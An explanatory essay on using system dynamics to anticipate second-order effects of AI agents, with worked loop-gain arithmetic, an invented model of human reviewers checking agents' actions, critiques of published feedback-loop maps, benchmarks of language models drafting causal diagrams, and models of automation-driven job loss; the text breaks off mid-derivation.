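# Anticipating the second-order effects of AI agents on society with system dynamics

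## Second-order effects, feedback loops and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A first-order effect is a direct result of deploying one, such as a lower cost for a task. A second-order effect is a consequence of a first-order effect, and it often appears later and in another part of society. For example, a law firm whose agents draft contracts cheaply may hire fewer trainees, and ten years later the courts may be short of experienced lawyers. Some second-order effects also influence their original causes, forming feedback loops. A list of consequences represents these loops poorly because each consequence in a loop is also a cause. System dynamics is a method for modeling them. Its users describe a system as quantities that build up and run down, specify what drives each one, and simulate the whole system over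 time.

### AI agents and how widely people use them

Where a chatbot writes a reply, an agent opens files, runs commands, works through websites and changes things, usually for many steps before a person looks again. In practice the two overlap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, with Codex, an OpenAI agent first built for programming. In one week of June 2026, about 60% of the exchanges on Codex used at least one outside tool, but so did 22% of those on ChatGPT. Agents have reached the household too. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), OpenAI offers subscribers an assistant that might notice a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request.

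Most people who use AI do not yet use agents. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Its two main agents, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had a little over 35 million, according to IT之家's news report on the same event, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the total, but it is up from 10 million ten weeks earlier, when ChatGPT Work had only just launched, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026).

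Counting users also understates the change, because people who adopt agents hand them a great deal of work. Johnston and colleagues found that in June 2026, 17.3% of users on organisational accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet Codex produced 63% of all the text that the two products generated for organisations. The second figure matters more for second-order effects because delegation, the share of a task or decision that people hand to AI, is what erodes skills and removes jobs.

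Large firms are ahead of smaller ones in adopting AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. AI use appears lower still across all American firms, most of which are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that only 18% of firms used AI of any kind around the start of 2026, though the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

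### From a chain of effects to a loop

Suppose a city widens a congested road. The first-order effect is that trips take less time. As second-order effects, some people who used to take the train start to drive, and others move to cheaper houses further out. The new drivers use the same road, so trips slow down again, which turns the chain of effects into a feedback loop. John Sterman, who teaches system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses road building as an example of "policy resistance", in which a system's response defeats the intervention. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) criticizes officials who blame such results on side effects, writing, "There are no side effects—only effects." On this view, people use the term "side effects" for effects they failed to anticipate.

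A chain of effects becomes a feedback loop when its last effect changes its first cause. The road has at least two such loops. In one, faster trips attract drivers, and the extra drivers make trips slower. This is a balancing loop, which counteracts a change. In the other, crowding leads residents to demand another lane, the new lane makes outer suburbs attractive, and the growing suburbs fill the road again, so residents demand yet another lane. This is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change. Either kind can be good or bad. The balancing loop here makes the city's commute slow again, and a reinforcing loop can build up savings as easily as debts. Popular writing sometimes mistakenly calls a harmful reinforcing loop a "negative feedback loop", but in engineering negative feedback is the balancing kind.

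Writers on AI agents propose loops with the same structure. A person who delegates a task gets less practice at it, grows worse at it, and so delegates more of it. When firms replace staff with agents, those staff have less to spend, so other firms sell less and look for savings of their own. Other proposed loops would be balancing, such as when an agent makes an expensive mistake and its user goes back to checking everything for a while. Such loops are easy to draw, but a drawing alone doesn't show whether a loop is strong, weak, or so slow that other events will outweigh its effects.

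### Stocks, flows and delays

Feedback loops act on stocks, which are quantities that accumulate over time, such as unemployed workers or the water in a bathtub. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. People often confuse the two. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs each month and 80,000 find new ones, so unemployment grows by 20,000 a month. If layoffs then ease to 90,000 and hiring stays the same, unemployment still rises by 10,000 a month. It will fall only when fewer people lose jobs than find them. Similarly, Sterman points out that a nation's debt keeps growing while the government reduces its deficit.

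Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested how well people grasp this. They showed graduate students at MIT a graph of the water running into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the water level. The task involved no feedback or delays, but only 36% drew the level correctly, and many of the rest gave it the same shape as the flow. Sterman suspected that the graph itself was the trouble, so he tried an easier one, which showed how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Of 172 subjects, 94% could tell when the most people entered and when the most left. Only 42% could tell when the store was fullest, which is when departures overtake arrivals, and 17% thought the graph did not contain the answer.

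A delay is the time between a cause and its effect, and delays decide much of how a balancing loop behaves. John Morecroft, formerly of London Business School, gives the standard formula for a manager who is trying to bring some resource up to a target. As Morecroft (2025), in *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025*, has it:

corrective action = (desired resource − apparent resource) / time to correct the gap

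Suppose a firm has 60 people who can check its agents' work and wants 100. If it aims to correct the gap over four months, it starts by hiring 40/4 = 10 people a month. Hiring slows to 5 a month when the firm has 80 reviewers, and the total approaches 100 without passing it. But the formula uses the apparent gap, which can differ from the real one. If new reviewers need six months of training and the manager counts only those who have finished, the apparent gap stays at 40 for half a year and hiring continues at 10 a month. By the time the first ten qualify, the firm has hired 60 people to fill 40 places. It will end up with too many reviewers and stop hiring, perhaps for too long.

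The firm can overshoot only because its trainees are a second stock. Morecroft retells a classic argument by Mass and Senge (1975) about rabbits in a closed field. At first births exceed deaths and the population grows in a reinforcing loop, since more rabbits have more young. As the field fills up, food runs short, lives get shorter and deaths catch up with births. If births and deaths depend only on the present number of rabbits, the population cannot shoot past its limit and then crash, because once births equal deaths the number stops changing and so do both rates. To overshoot or oscillate, a system needs at least one more stock, such as grass that takes a season to grow back or trainees who have not yet qualified.

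### Loop gain

How much a reinforcing loop matters depends on its loop gain: the size of the change that returns after one trip round the loop, as a fraction of the change that set it off. Imagine that a town loses 100 jobs, and that the spending which disappears with them costs another 50. The gain is 0.5. Those 50 cost 25 more, then 12.5, and so on, and the town ends up 200 jobs short. There is no need to add up the series. The total must equal the first push plus half of the total itself, and for any gain *g* below 1 this gives

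total = 100 / (1 − *g*)

With *g* = 0.5, the total is 100/0.5 = 200, so the reinforcing loop doubles the damage and then levels off. If the gain is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the formula no longer applies and the total grows until something else stops it. A balancing loop has a negative gain because part of the push returns with its sign reversed. With a gain of −0.5, a push of 100 shrinks to about 67.

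| Loop gain | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50 | 75 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 175 | 197 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 271 | 469 | 686 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 1,100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 210 | 331 | 772 | 1,853 | no limit |

This arithmetic makes forecasting difficult for two reasons. First, the total is far more sensitive to the gain when the gain is high. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 200 to 250, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 1,000 to 2,000. Second, loops with very different outcomes look similar in the early rounds. The total eventually levels off with a gain of 0.9 and keeps growing with a gain of 1.1, but after one round the totals are 190 and 210. If a round takes a year and the statistics are even slightly noisy, nobody will be able to tell the two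 loops apart in time to do much about it.

The gain of a loop is the product of the responses along it. If a loop has four links and each passes on 80% of a change, only about 41% of the change comes back. One weak link can therefore make a loop that looks alarming in a diagram fairly harmless, unless another link amplifies the change, which is a good reason to ask for evidence for each link. The gain can also change over time. In the rabbit example it falls as the field fills, which is how growth usually ends. The gain can also rise, and if it exceeds 1 only when a variable in the loop passes a certain level, that level is a tipping point, beyond which the system moves by itself towards a different lasting state.

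### Where system dynamics came from

Jay Forrester, an engineer, founded system dynamics at MIT in the 1950s by applying control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, to organisations. His *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) treated management as the conversion of information into action. The resulting models assume that people follow rules of thumb and act on information that may be late or wrong, rather than knowing everything relevant and choosing the best option. Forrester went on to model cities, in *Urban Dynamics* (1969), and then the population, industry and resources of the whole planet, work that led to the famous and much disputed World3 model.

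### Three meanings of "anticipating"

Anticipating the effects of AI agents can mean three things, and a method that works for one may be useless for another.

Anticipating a second-order effect can mean finding that a feedback loop exists. A planner who realises that a wider road will attract drivers has anticipated an effect, even without knowing how many will come. This requires knowing how the parts of a system connect, and people who work in the system often do. Morecroft regards the knowledge of experienced staff, much of it unwritten, as the richest source of information about a system's structure.

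Anticipation can mean predicting the pattern that the loop produces, such as whether the relief on the road lasts, fades or comes and goes. Morecroft trusts the same people much less to do this, because he thinks they cannot reliably work out what a set of loops will do, so their expectations often mislead. He considers simulation the only rigorous way to get from structure to behaviour. Sterman's department store task supports his doubts about people's predictions, since subjects who could read the graph still could not follow a single stock. It gives less support to his claim about simulation, because a simulation shows only the pattern produced by the loops its author included. A rigorous simulation will still give the wrong result if its author left out an important loop.

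Anticipating an effect can also mean predicting how large it will be and when it will happen, for example that a new road lane will be full by 2031. This requires a model with the right structure and the right numbers, including gains and delays that nobody may have measured. Even people who know an organisation well predict poorly over short periods. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce employment in their own organisations within a year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only about half that share reported a reduction. The share expecting one in the following year had risen to 39%.

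## How a system dynamics model is built and tested

System dynamicists have a fairly settled routine for building a model. They state a problem as behaviour over time, draw the loops that might produce it, sort the variables into stocks and flows, write equations, choose numerical values, and test the result before trying out policies. In *Issues to Consider While Developing a System Dynamics Model*, Keating (1999) gathered forty years of advice on these steps into a long checklist. The order is looser in practice, because modellers return to the equations, and sometimes to the loop diagram, when a test fails.

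### From a problem to a diagram

The first step is to choose a problem to model. Keating quotes a textbook's rule that "One models problems not systems." A system has no natural boundary, so someone modelling a whole company has no reason to leave anything out. In an invented example, a firm's AI agents issue refunds and change customers' accounts, and its staff check each action before it goes through. All the firm's numbers are invented too. "What will agents do to this firm?" is too broad a question to model, but the firm might ask why more faulty actions get past its reviewers each month while the reviewers' reports keep improving. The modeller graphs both trends, including how people expect them to continue. System dynamicists call this graph a reference mode, and the finished model has to reproduce it.

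Next comes the causal loop diagram, a drawing of variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that, other things being equal, the second variable moves in the same direction as the first. A minus sign means that it moves the opposite way. (Beginners often trip over the plus sign, since it also covers the case in which both variables fall.) For the firm, one loop might run:

actions per day → (−) minutes per action → (+) faults caught per action → (−) manager's trust in the agents → (+) actions per day

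More actions leave reviewers less time to check each one, so they catch fewer faults per action. The manager takes the drop as a sign that the agents are making fewer mistakes, and gives them more work. This loop has two minus signs. An even number of minus signs makes a loop reinforcing, because the reversals cancel out, and an odd number makes it balancing. The firm also has a balancing loop, in which missed faults are eventually discovered, when a customer complains or the accounts don't add up, and lower the manager's trust.

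The modeller also has to decide how long a period to simulate. Keating passes on a rule from control theory to run a model for five times its longest delay. If the longest delay is the four months that faults take to surface, the simulation should cover 20 months. The checklist also warns against trusting a model beyond a narrow period when the structure of the problem is changing and the model doesn't allow for it. This seriously limits models of AI agents' effects, because the number of people using OpenAI's main agents more than tripled in ten weeks in 2026.

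### Equations for a review queue

To turn the drawing into a simulation, the modeller identifies the variables that accumulate, which are called stocks. Undiscovered faults are a stock, with missed faults flowing in each day and late discoveries flowing out. The daily volume of work is also a stock, because it stays the same until the manager changes it.

Suppose the reviewers have 4,000 minutes a day between them and spend 10 minutes on each action if they can. The agents get 2% of their actions wrong. Then:

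minutes per action = 4,000 / actions per day, up to a maximum of 10

share of faults caught = 1 − e^(−minutes per action / 5)

faults missed per day = 0.02 × actions per day × (1 − share of faults caught)

The second equation describes diminishing returns. Five minutes of checking finds 63% of the faults, and another five finds 63% of the remainder, for a total of 86%.

At first the agents carry out 300 actions a day. The reviewers spend ten minutes checking each one, or 3,000 minutes in total, and have time to spare. They catch 5.2 of the six faulty actions and miss 0.8. Then the volume doubles to 600 actions a day. Checking each for ten minutes would take 6,000 minutes, so the reviewers cut their time to 6.7 minutes per action to keep up. They now miss 3.2 faults a day, four times as many as before, but the share of actions in which they catch a fault falls from 1.73% to 1.47%. The manager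 sees only this share and believes the agents have improved, because it would also fall if they had.

The model still needs a rule for how the manager responds when the figure falls below its old level of 1.73%. Suppose that each month the manager raises the volume by the same percentage that the figure is below that level. After the doubling, the figure is 14.8% below it, so the manager raises the volume from 600 to 689, which closes the feedback loop.

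| Month | Actions per day | Minutes per action | Faults caught per 100 actions | Faults missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 10.0 | 1.73 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 600 | 6.7 | 1.47 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 689 | 5.8 | 1.37 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 831 | 4.8 | 1.24 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 1,067 | 3.7 | 1.05 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 1,484 | 2.7 | 0.83 | 17.3 |

The monthly increases grow from 15% to 39% because each one lowers the figure the manager watches. By month 5, the reviewers miss more than half of all faults, while that figure is at its lowest yet. This is a small example of oversight erosion, a gradual fall in people's ability or willingness to check and correct agents. The model can't show how real reviewers behave under such pressure, so that has to be tested in experiments.

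The loop also has a tipping point at 400 actions a day. Up to that volume, the reviewers have their full 10 minutes, the figure stays at 1.73% and the manager changes nothing. Above it, the volume starts to climb by itself, slowly at first. At 420 actions a day, the first monthly increase would be only 1.6%, which few firms would notice.

### Testing the equations

The simplest test is whether the units agree. Minutes per day divided by actions per day gives minutes per action, so the first equation passes. The test catches mistakes such as adding a monthly count of complaints to a stock that the model updates daily.

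In an extreme-conditions test, the modeller sets variables to extreme values and checks whether the results still make sense. Keating suggests checking whether any denominator can reach zero. This happens in the review model when there are no actions: the first equation divides 4,000 by zero, and only the 10-minute maximum prevents an infinite review time. Reviewers with no time correctly miss every fault, but those with unlimited time catch every fault, which is doubtful because some faults are invisible to anyone who looks only at the action itself. The worst failure appears in a longer run, where the manager is sending more than 90,000 actions a day by month 12. A firm that began with 300 is unlikely to have that much work to give, so the model lacks at least one limit.

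Calibration means choosing a model's numbers so that its output matches past data. The firm could estimate the 5 in the second equation directly, by planting known faults among the actions and counting how many the reviewers find at different speeds. It would then run the behaviour-reproduction test, which starts the model in the past and compares its output with what happened. A model can pass this test even if its structure is wrong. For example, if all the firm's records come from days with fewer than 400 actions, a model without the loop will fit them as perfectly as a model with it. Keating cites a similar warning from the system dynamicists Mass and Senge that statistical tests of fit show whether the data are good enough to estimate a model's numbers more than whether its structure is right. A harder test is to compare a model's forecasts with what happened afterwards.

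Sensitivity tests show which numbers are worth measuring. Keating describes the aim as separating the "insensitive many" from the "critical few". In the review model, halving the agents' fault rate halves the number of missed faults but does not change the growth in volume, because the manager responds to a percentage fall. The speed at which reviewers find faults matters far more. Changing the 5 in the second equation to a 2 would reduce the manager's first increase from 14.8% to 2.9%.

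### Late discovery of missed faults

The missing limit could be the balancing loop. Suppose every missed fault surfaces after a fixed delay. Late discoveries usually run at 0.8 a day, and the manager goes back to 300 actions a day at the end of any month (20 working days) in which they reach 3 a day.

If the delay is one month, the faults that reviewers missed in month 1 surface in month 2, at 3.2 a day, and the manager cuts the volume. The reviewers have missed about 150 faults over the two months.

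With a delay of four months, late discoveries stay at 0.8 a day until the end of month 4, so the manager now has two figures that are reassuring but wrong. The alarm comes in month 5, when the agents are carrying out 1,484 actions a day, and by the end of that month the reviewers have missed about 824 faults. Making the delay four times as long has led to more than five times as many missed faults, because the reinforcing loop was speeding up while the manager waited.

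About 761 of those 824 faults are still undiscovered when the manager cuts the volume. Late discoveries therefore keep rising for four more months, to 17 a day in month 9, even though the reviewers are back to 10 minutes per action and missing very little. A manager who forgets the delay will think the cut has failed, and may get rid of the agents altogether. A firm makes the same error when it keeps hiring reviewers because it doesn't count its trainees.

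With both loops in place, the modeller can try policies. Suppose faults surface after one month and the firm buys better agents, which make half as many mistakes. The reviewers now miss only 1.6 faults a day in month 1 and 2.2 in month 2, too few to set off the alarm. The alarm comes two months later than before, and by then the reviewers have missed about 239 faults instead of 150, so better agents have made the outcome worse. This result depends on how the alarm is set. If the manager instead reacts when late discoveries reach 3.7 times their usual level, which with the original agents is the same 3 a day, better agents halve the total to about 75. Keating quotes Sterman's term for this, policy sensitivity, which exists when a change in assumptions reverses whether a policy is desirable. Sterman considers it far more important than a change in the numbers alone.

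Another policy is to have a second person recheck a sample of approved actions. The firm can then estimate the share of faults that its reviewers catch. When the volume doubles, that share falls from 86% to 74%. Managers would not misread this as an improvement, so the reinforcing loop never starts in the model.

A working modeller would refine this model before showing it to anyone. Forrester's rule, as Keating gives it, sets the simulation's time step at a quarter to a tenth of the shortest time constant. For a one-month delay, that means a step of two to five working days instead of a month. The checklist also recommends being suspicious of all-or-nothing rules like the manager's alarm, since people often respond more gradually.

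### Published maps of AI's effects

All these simulations share one causal loop diagram, whether faults surface after one month or four and whether reviewers are quick or slow. One arrow in it, from the number of actions to the time spent on each, has no effect below 400 actions a day. A causal loop diagram marks each link plus or minus but doesn't give a loop's gain or delay, so nobody can tell from it which loop will dominate. Each loop drawn is a hypothesis that certain causes feed back on one another and that this feedback matters, and it needs testing like any other hypothesis.

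Several published accounts of AI's effects stop at drawing the feedback loops. One is *Seven Feedback Loops*, an essay on Futurium, a European Commission website for user contributions. In its first loop, AI adoption causes layoffs, laid-off workers spend less, revenue falls, and companies adopt more AI. Other loops involve failing banks, distrust of institutions, poorer countries' dependence on foreign AI, outdated schooling and a shrinking number of highly skilled jobs. The seventh, a mismatch between fast technology and slow institutions, is supposed to intensify the others.

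The essay supports its arrows mainly with statistics about single variables. It describes the first loop as already active, citing a figure that 40% of employers plan to cut staff because of AI. Even if accurate, that figure supports only the arrow from adoption to layoffs. The loop also requires falling revenue to make firms adopt more AI, and the figure is not evidence of that. The essay also relies on a claim, sourced to a LinkedIn post and a university blog, that only 3% to 7% of productivity gains reach workers' pay. It gives four scenarios probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% without deriving them. It also has no balancing loops, so anyone who reasons from the diagram alone will conclude that every disturbance grows.

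*Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* (Humayoon, 2025), also published on Futurium, maps nine loops. The first six cover much the same subjects as *Seven Feedback Loops*, in the same order, so the resemblance shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Humayoon's essay is more open than *Seven Feedback Loops* about what is missing. It proposes indicators for some loops, such as the wage share of GDP and the ratio of household debt to income, but notes that they need "no data" yet, only a direction. It also concedes that the seventh loop describes a state in which the other loops run at once, rather than a causal loop like the first six.

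The essay's main argument is about that state. Humayoon thinks the danger comes less from the strength of any one loop than from several becoming active in the same short period, each using up money or public trust that could have been used to correct the others. The published summary supports this claim about timing with only loose ranges, such as "years to decades" for institutions to adapt. Humayoon offers a fuller version with mathematics to readers who ask for it. When a reader pointed out that Europe's weaknesses are older than AI, Humayoon agreed in May 2026 that such a general analysis needs local calibration.

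Hong, Liu and Wang interviewed 16 technology workers in China, aged 24 to 30, for *A Systems Lens on AI-Driven Job Redesign and Early-Career Adaptation* (2026), and sorted their answers into feedback loops. In one reinforcing loop, AI makes workers more productive, so managers expect more of them, and they rely on AI more. One interviewee said the boss knows AI can help and so hands out more tasks. In another reinforcing loop, good experiences with AI build trust, which leads to more use. In the balancing loops, a growing workload turns people against AI, and opaque systems make them distrust it.

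Interviews like these are good evidence for single links, because the interviewees have watched the causes operate, but they are poor evidence of which loop is stronger. On their poster, Hong and colleagues list the interviewees whose accounts support each of four loops, two reinforcing and two balancing. Interviewees 5 to 16 support all four, and interviewee 4 supports two. Since the same dozen people describe every loop, their support doesn't show whether a worker will end up empowered or overloaded. The poster mentions simulations that forecast both outcomes, along with a third in which algorithms control the work. But it lists a stock-and-flow model as future work, and the abstract presents these paths as "dynamic hypotheses", not as results of formal simulation.

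Other maps have a similar basis. *Societal Change in the Age of AI* (2026) combines a literature review with six expert consultations and leaves measurement for later. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) also interviewed six experts for *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, and they warn readers to treat the interviews as illustrations, not evidence. Such maps can still help with the first step of anticipation, identifying loops that might exist, but they are not a sound basis for dates or probabilities.

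### Diagrams drafted by language models

A trained person used to need days or weeks to draw a diagram from a pile of documents. Language models now do it in seconds or minutes. Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *From text to map*, built a program on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and tested it on 20 passages from the system dynamics literature that describe published diagrams. On average, the program recovered 59% of the links and 66% of the loops. It found about 83% of the links in the four smallest diagrams, which had four to six links each, but only about 42% in the four largest, which had 21 to 23. A perfect score was impossible because some of the passages left out parts of their diagrams.

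In a later study, *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) asked 11 AI models to turn short texts into diagrams. The texts used invented nouns in sentences of the form "the more of these there are, the fewer of those there are", so the models couldn't rely on what they knew about the world, and each text had exactly one right answer. Other tests asked for a diagram of a real subject, such as road rage, with a set number of variables or loops. The best model passed 92.9% of all the tests. When models failed to follow the instructions, it was usually because they drew too few feedback loops, which is a problem for a tool meant to find feedback.

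The test suite has grown since. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, describe a newer kind of test, in which a model reads a short text about a real situation, such as a pandemic, and has to include the variables and links that experts consider essential. In July 2026 Metcalf and Schoenberg reported scores for seven models from Google and Anthropic:

| Task | Causal loop diagrams | Stock-and-flow models |
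|---|---|---|
| Transcribing simple sentences | 83–100% | 78–89% |
| Adding links to an existing model | 63–100% | 44–89% |
| Including the links experts consider essential | 0–33% | 33–67% |
| Following instructions | 67–89% | 33–67% |
| Fixing errors in a model | not tested | 0–43% |

The third row matters most for anticipating second-order effects, but it is the least certain because each score is based on only three tests. A score of 33% means that a model passed one. All seven models have successors that may do better. Still, the gap between the first and third rows is so large that a good transcription score is weak evidence that a model will find the mechanisms that matter.

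The tests of essential links don't penalize extra links, which are a common fault. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran the 53 diagram tests on a wider range of models. When the instructions limited the diagram's size, models running in the cloud invented extra links 33% of the time, and models running on a desktop computer 49%. *InsightFlow* (2026) compares a language model's diagrams of 46 therapy sessions with those of human annotators. Where a clinician might draw a chain from A to B to C, the model often added a shortcut from A straight to C, forming a triangle. Its diagrams had 1.06 triangles on average, against 0.40 and 0.14 for the two annotators.

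Experts generally found the extra links plausible, and the links do little harm in a diagram, but they can do a lot in a simulation. If A affects B, B affects C, and C affects A, and each link passes on 80% of a change, the loop's gain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so a disturbance roughly doubles and then levels off. If a shortcut from A to C then counts the effect through B a second time, the change reaching C doubles, the gain rises to about 1.02, and the same disturbance grows without limit.

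Language models seem to be better at judging which way a link runs than whether it exists. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports tests on networks whose true links are known. On average, the model was right about a link's direction roughly 90% of the time and about its existence roughly 70% of the time. On two of the networks, it was right about existence only 52% and 44% of the time. One easy mistake is to link a kinked breathing tube directly to a lung problem that it could cause only indirectly, the same kind of shortcut as in the therapy diagrams.

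Liu and Keith (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation*, found that carefully designed prompts can produce diagrams comparable in quality to those of experts. Their task was to turn an already written hypothesis into a diagram, so the result fits the high transcription scores and doesn't contradict the low scores for essential links.

Language models may be more useful for reviewing system dynamics models than for writing them. When Metcalf and Schoenberg asked the same seven language models to identify and explain the errors in a stock-and-flow model, they scored 71% to 100%, far above their scores for correcting the errors. *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models* describes a way to use language models for review. The method's developers had a language model draft a diagram of the risk of power cuts many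 times and compared the drafts with a diagram by human experts. A link that appears in most of the drafts but not in the experts' diagram is worth examining. It isn't necessarily real, since a language model can repeat the same mistake in every draft, so the developers recommend the method only as a first check before human review.

Schoenberg and colleagues see two risks in making diagrams so easy to produce. People may build many poor models, and more people may stop at the diagram and never simulate it. System dynamicists were already arguing about this habit in the 1990s.

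## Job losses and falling consumer demand

Both Futurium essays start from the same loop, in which layoffs reduce consumer spending and falling sales lead firms to automate more. A scenario that Citrini Research published in February 2026 relies on a version of this loop that does not slow down on its own. Several researchers have modeled parts of the loop with equations, not just diagrams. Three of their models, one from a team led from Sydney and two from economists in the United States and China, produce worrying results. Only one of the three includes the last step, in which falling sales lead firms to automate more.

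### The loop and what could counteract it

*Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* (Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop most fully. People who lose professional jobs compete for lower-paid ones, which pushes down wages there too. Households then earn and buy less, so even firms that use no AI need fewer staff. People who still have good jobs worry about losing them and also spend less. The authors expect this only if firms replace labour with AI beyond some threshold. Below it, they think AI would mostly make workers more productive, lower prices and create jobs.

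Several balancing loops could stop the process. One is the creation of new work for people, which economists call the reinstatement effect. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) accepts that new tasks have largely made up for automation in the past, but cites research showing that new work has not always kept pace over the last four decades. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that empirical studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

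Lower prices could also protect jobs. If agents make a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that firms need as many people as before. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI workers compete with people for job openings. The arrival of AI added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when customers responded weakly to price changes, but almost nothing when they responded strongly. This loop works only if firms pass their savings on. Genre and Parpais report on an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, which expected no significant fall in their selling prices in the near term.

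When more people are looking for work, wages tend to fall, so a firm saves less by replacing a person. This creates a balancing loop that slows further job losses. But workers on lower wages also spend less, which strengthens the loop between job losses and falling demand.

Finally, governments can replace lost spending. Unemployment benefits do some of this automatically. Occhipinti and colleagues doubt that stimulus payments or lower interest rates would do enough, because people who expect worse times may save the money, and firms that expect weak demand may not invest even when they can borrow cheaply. This objection applies less to benefits for people who have just lost their income, since most of them can't afford to save.

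### The Australian model

Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, turned the argument into a system dynamics model of Australia. *Scientific Reports* later published the study as *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* (2025).

In the 2024 version, the model has four stocks: the population, the number of "underutilised" people (those who are unemployed or want more hours), the rate at which underutilisation sets in, and the amount of capital per unit of labour. AI counts as capital. Capital per unit of labour grows by a fixed percentage each year, and the more of it there is, the faster the onset rate rises. People then become underutilised according to this equation:

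people becoming underutilised per year = (onset rate × labour force − people already underutilised) / 5 years

This has the same form as Morecroft's formula for a manager closing a gap. People leave the stock when they die or when new jobs appear, which happens at a fixed rate of 0.21% of the labour force per year.

Underutilisation reduces income because people lose hours of work and the surplus of labour pushes down wages. Meanwhile, extra capital raises productivity, which lowers prices for half of household spending. The model divides income per head by prices to get a "consumption index", which measures what people can afford.

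In the baseline, capital per unit of labour grows by 1.8% a year, its average rate from 1995 to 2023. In the other scenarios, AI makes it grow faster. The table gives the median differences from the baseline in mid-2050.

| Growth in capital per unit of labour | Underutilised people | Disposable income per head | Consumption index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | +37% | −13% | −8% |
| 7% a year | +98% | −26% | −21% |
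| 10% a year | +137% | −32% | −28% |

The best-known results, a doubling of underutilisation and a 26% fall in income per head, come from the middle row. In the published abstract, underutilisation is double the "current level", but in the 2024 version it is double the 2050 baseline, in which the number of underutilised people has already risen from 1.4 million to about 2.8 million. The 7% scenario ends with about 5.5 million, which works out at 28% of the labour force, up from 10% in 2023.

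The fall in income depends heavily on an assumption about how underutilisation affects wages. In the 7% scenario, the equations imply that lost hours reduce income per head by about 8% and lower wages then take about 20% off what remains, which together give the 26% fall (0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74). The wage effect comes from a curve that the team drew to approximate an estimate by Australia's central bank. On that curve, doubling today's rate of underutilisation cuts average income by 20%.

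None of the four balancing loops is complete in this model. Lower wages reduce income but never make people more attractive to hire. Lower prices help consumers, but the team capped the fall at 20%, so with half of income affected, lower prices can add at most 11% to purchasing power. The team chose the rate of job creation, which doesn't respond to anything else in the model. Public spending appears only as one possible reason for setting that rate higher.

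The reinforcing loop is also incomplete, because no equation connects consumption to hiring or automation. When consumption falls, nothing else in the model changes. The model does have a threshold, which depends on how fast capital and jobs grow, beyond which consumption ends up below the baseline. The published title calls this a tipping point, but passing the threshold doesn't make the modeled economy move further by itself, because the growth that drives the equations is the same on both sides.

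The claim that Australia would need 10.8 times as much job creation comes from a different scenario, with 11% growth from 2025 to 2045, chosen to represent AI taking over a quarter of current work. The multiple sounds less extreme given the model's low baseline of 0.21% of the labour force, or about 31,000 jobs in 2023. Multiplying that by 10.8 gives about 330,000 jobs a year, each with enough hours to take someone out of underutilisation. Timing also matters. With 7% growth in capital and six times the usual job creation, people in the model can at first afford more than in the baseline, but later they can afford less.

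The study gives a 95% interval of 20.6% to 31.8% for the fall in income, but Occhipinti and colleagues warn against reading it as a confidence interval. It comes from 200 runs in which they varied four numbers: the rate of job creation, the underlying rise in the onset rate, the ratio of underemployed to unemployed people, and the share of income that benefits from lower prices. They didn't vary the five-year delay, which is their own estimate, or any of the model's four curves, including the wage curve that accounts for most of the fall. The interval also doesn't account for feedback loops missing from the model.

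### Why firms might automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use a model to explain why firms might not hold back from layoffs even when every firm can see that layoffs will shrink its market. In the model, *N* identical firms each decide what share *a* of their tasks to automate, and all of them know exactly what will happen to demand.

Automating a task saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Workers who lose their jobs recover part of their income through new work or benefits, and would have spent only part of the rest on the firms' products, so each automated task reduces total sales by an amount *ℓ*. Tasks also become harder to automate as a firm goes on, and a friction *k* sets how quickly. The change in a firm's profit, per task it started with, is:

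*s* × *a* − *ℓ* × (average *a* across all firms) − *k* × *a*² / 2

The firm's own choice makes up only 1/*N* of the average. If it automates slightly more, it gains *s*, loses *ℓ*/*N* in sales and pays *k* × *a* in friction. It stops when these cancel out:

each firm's choice: *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

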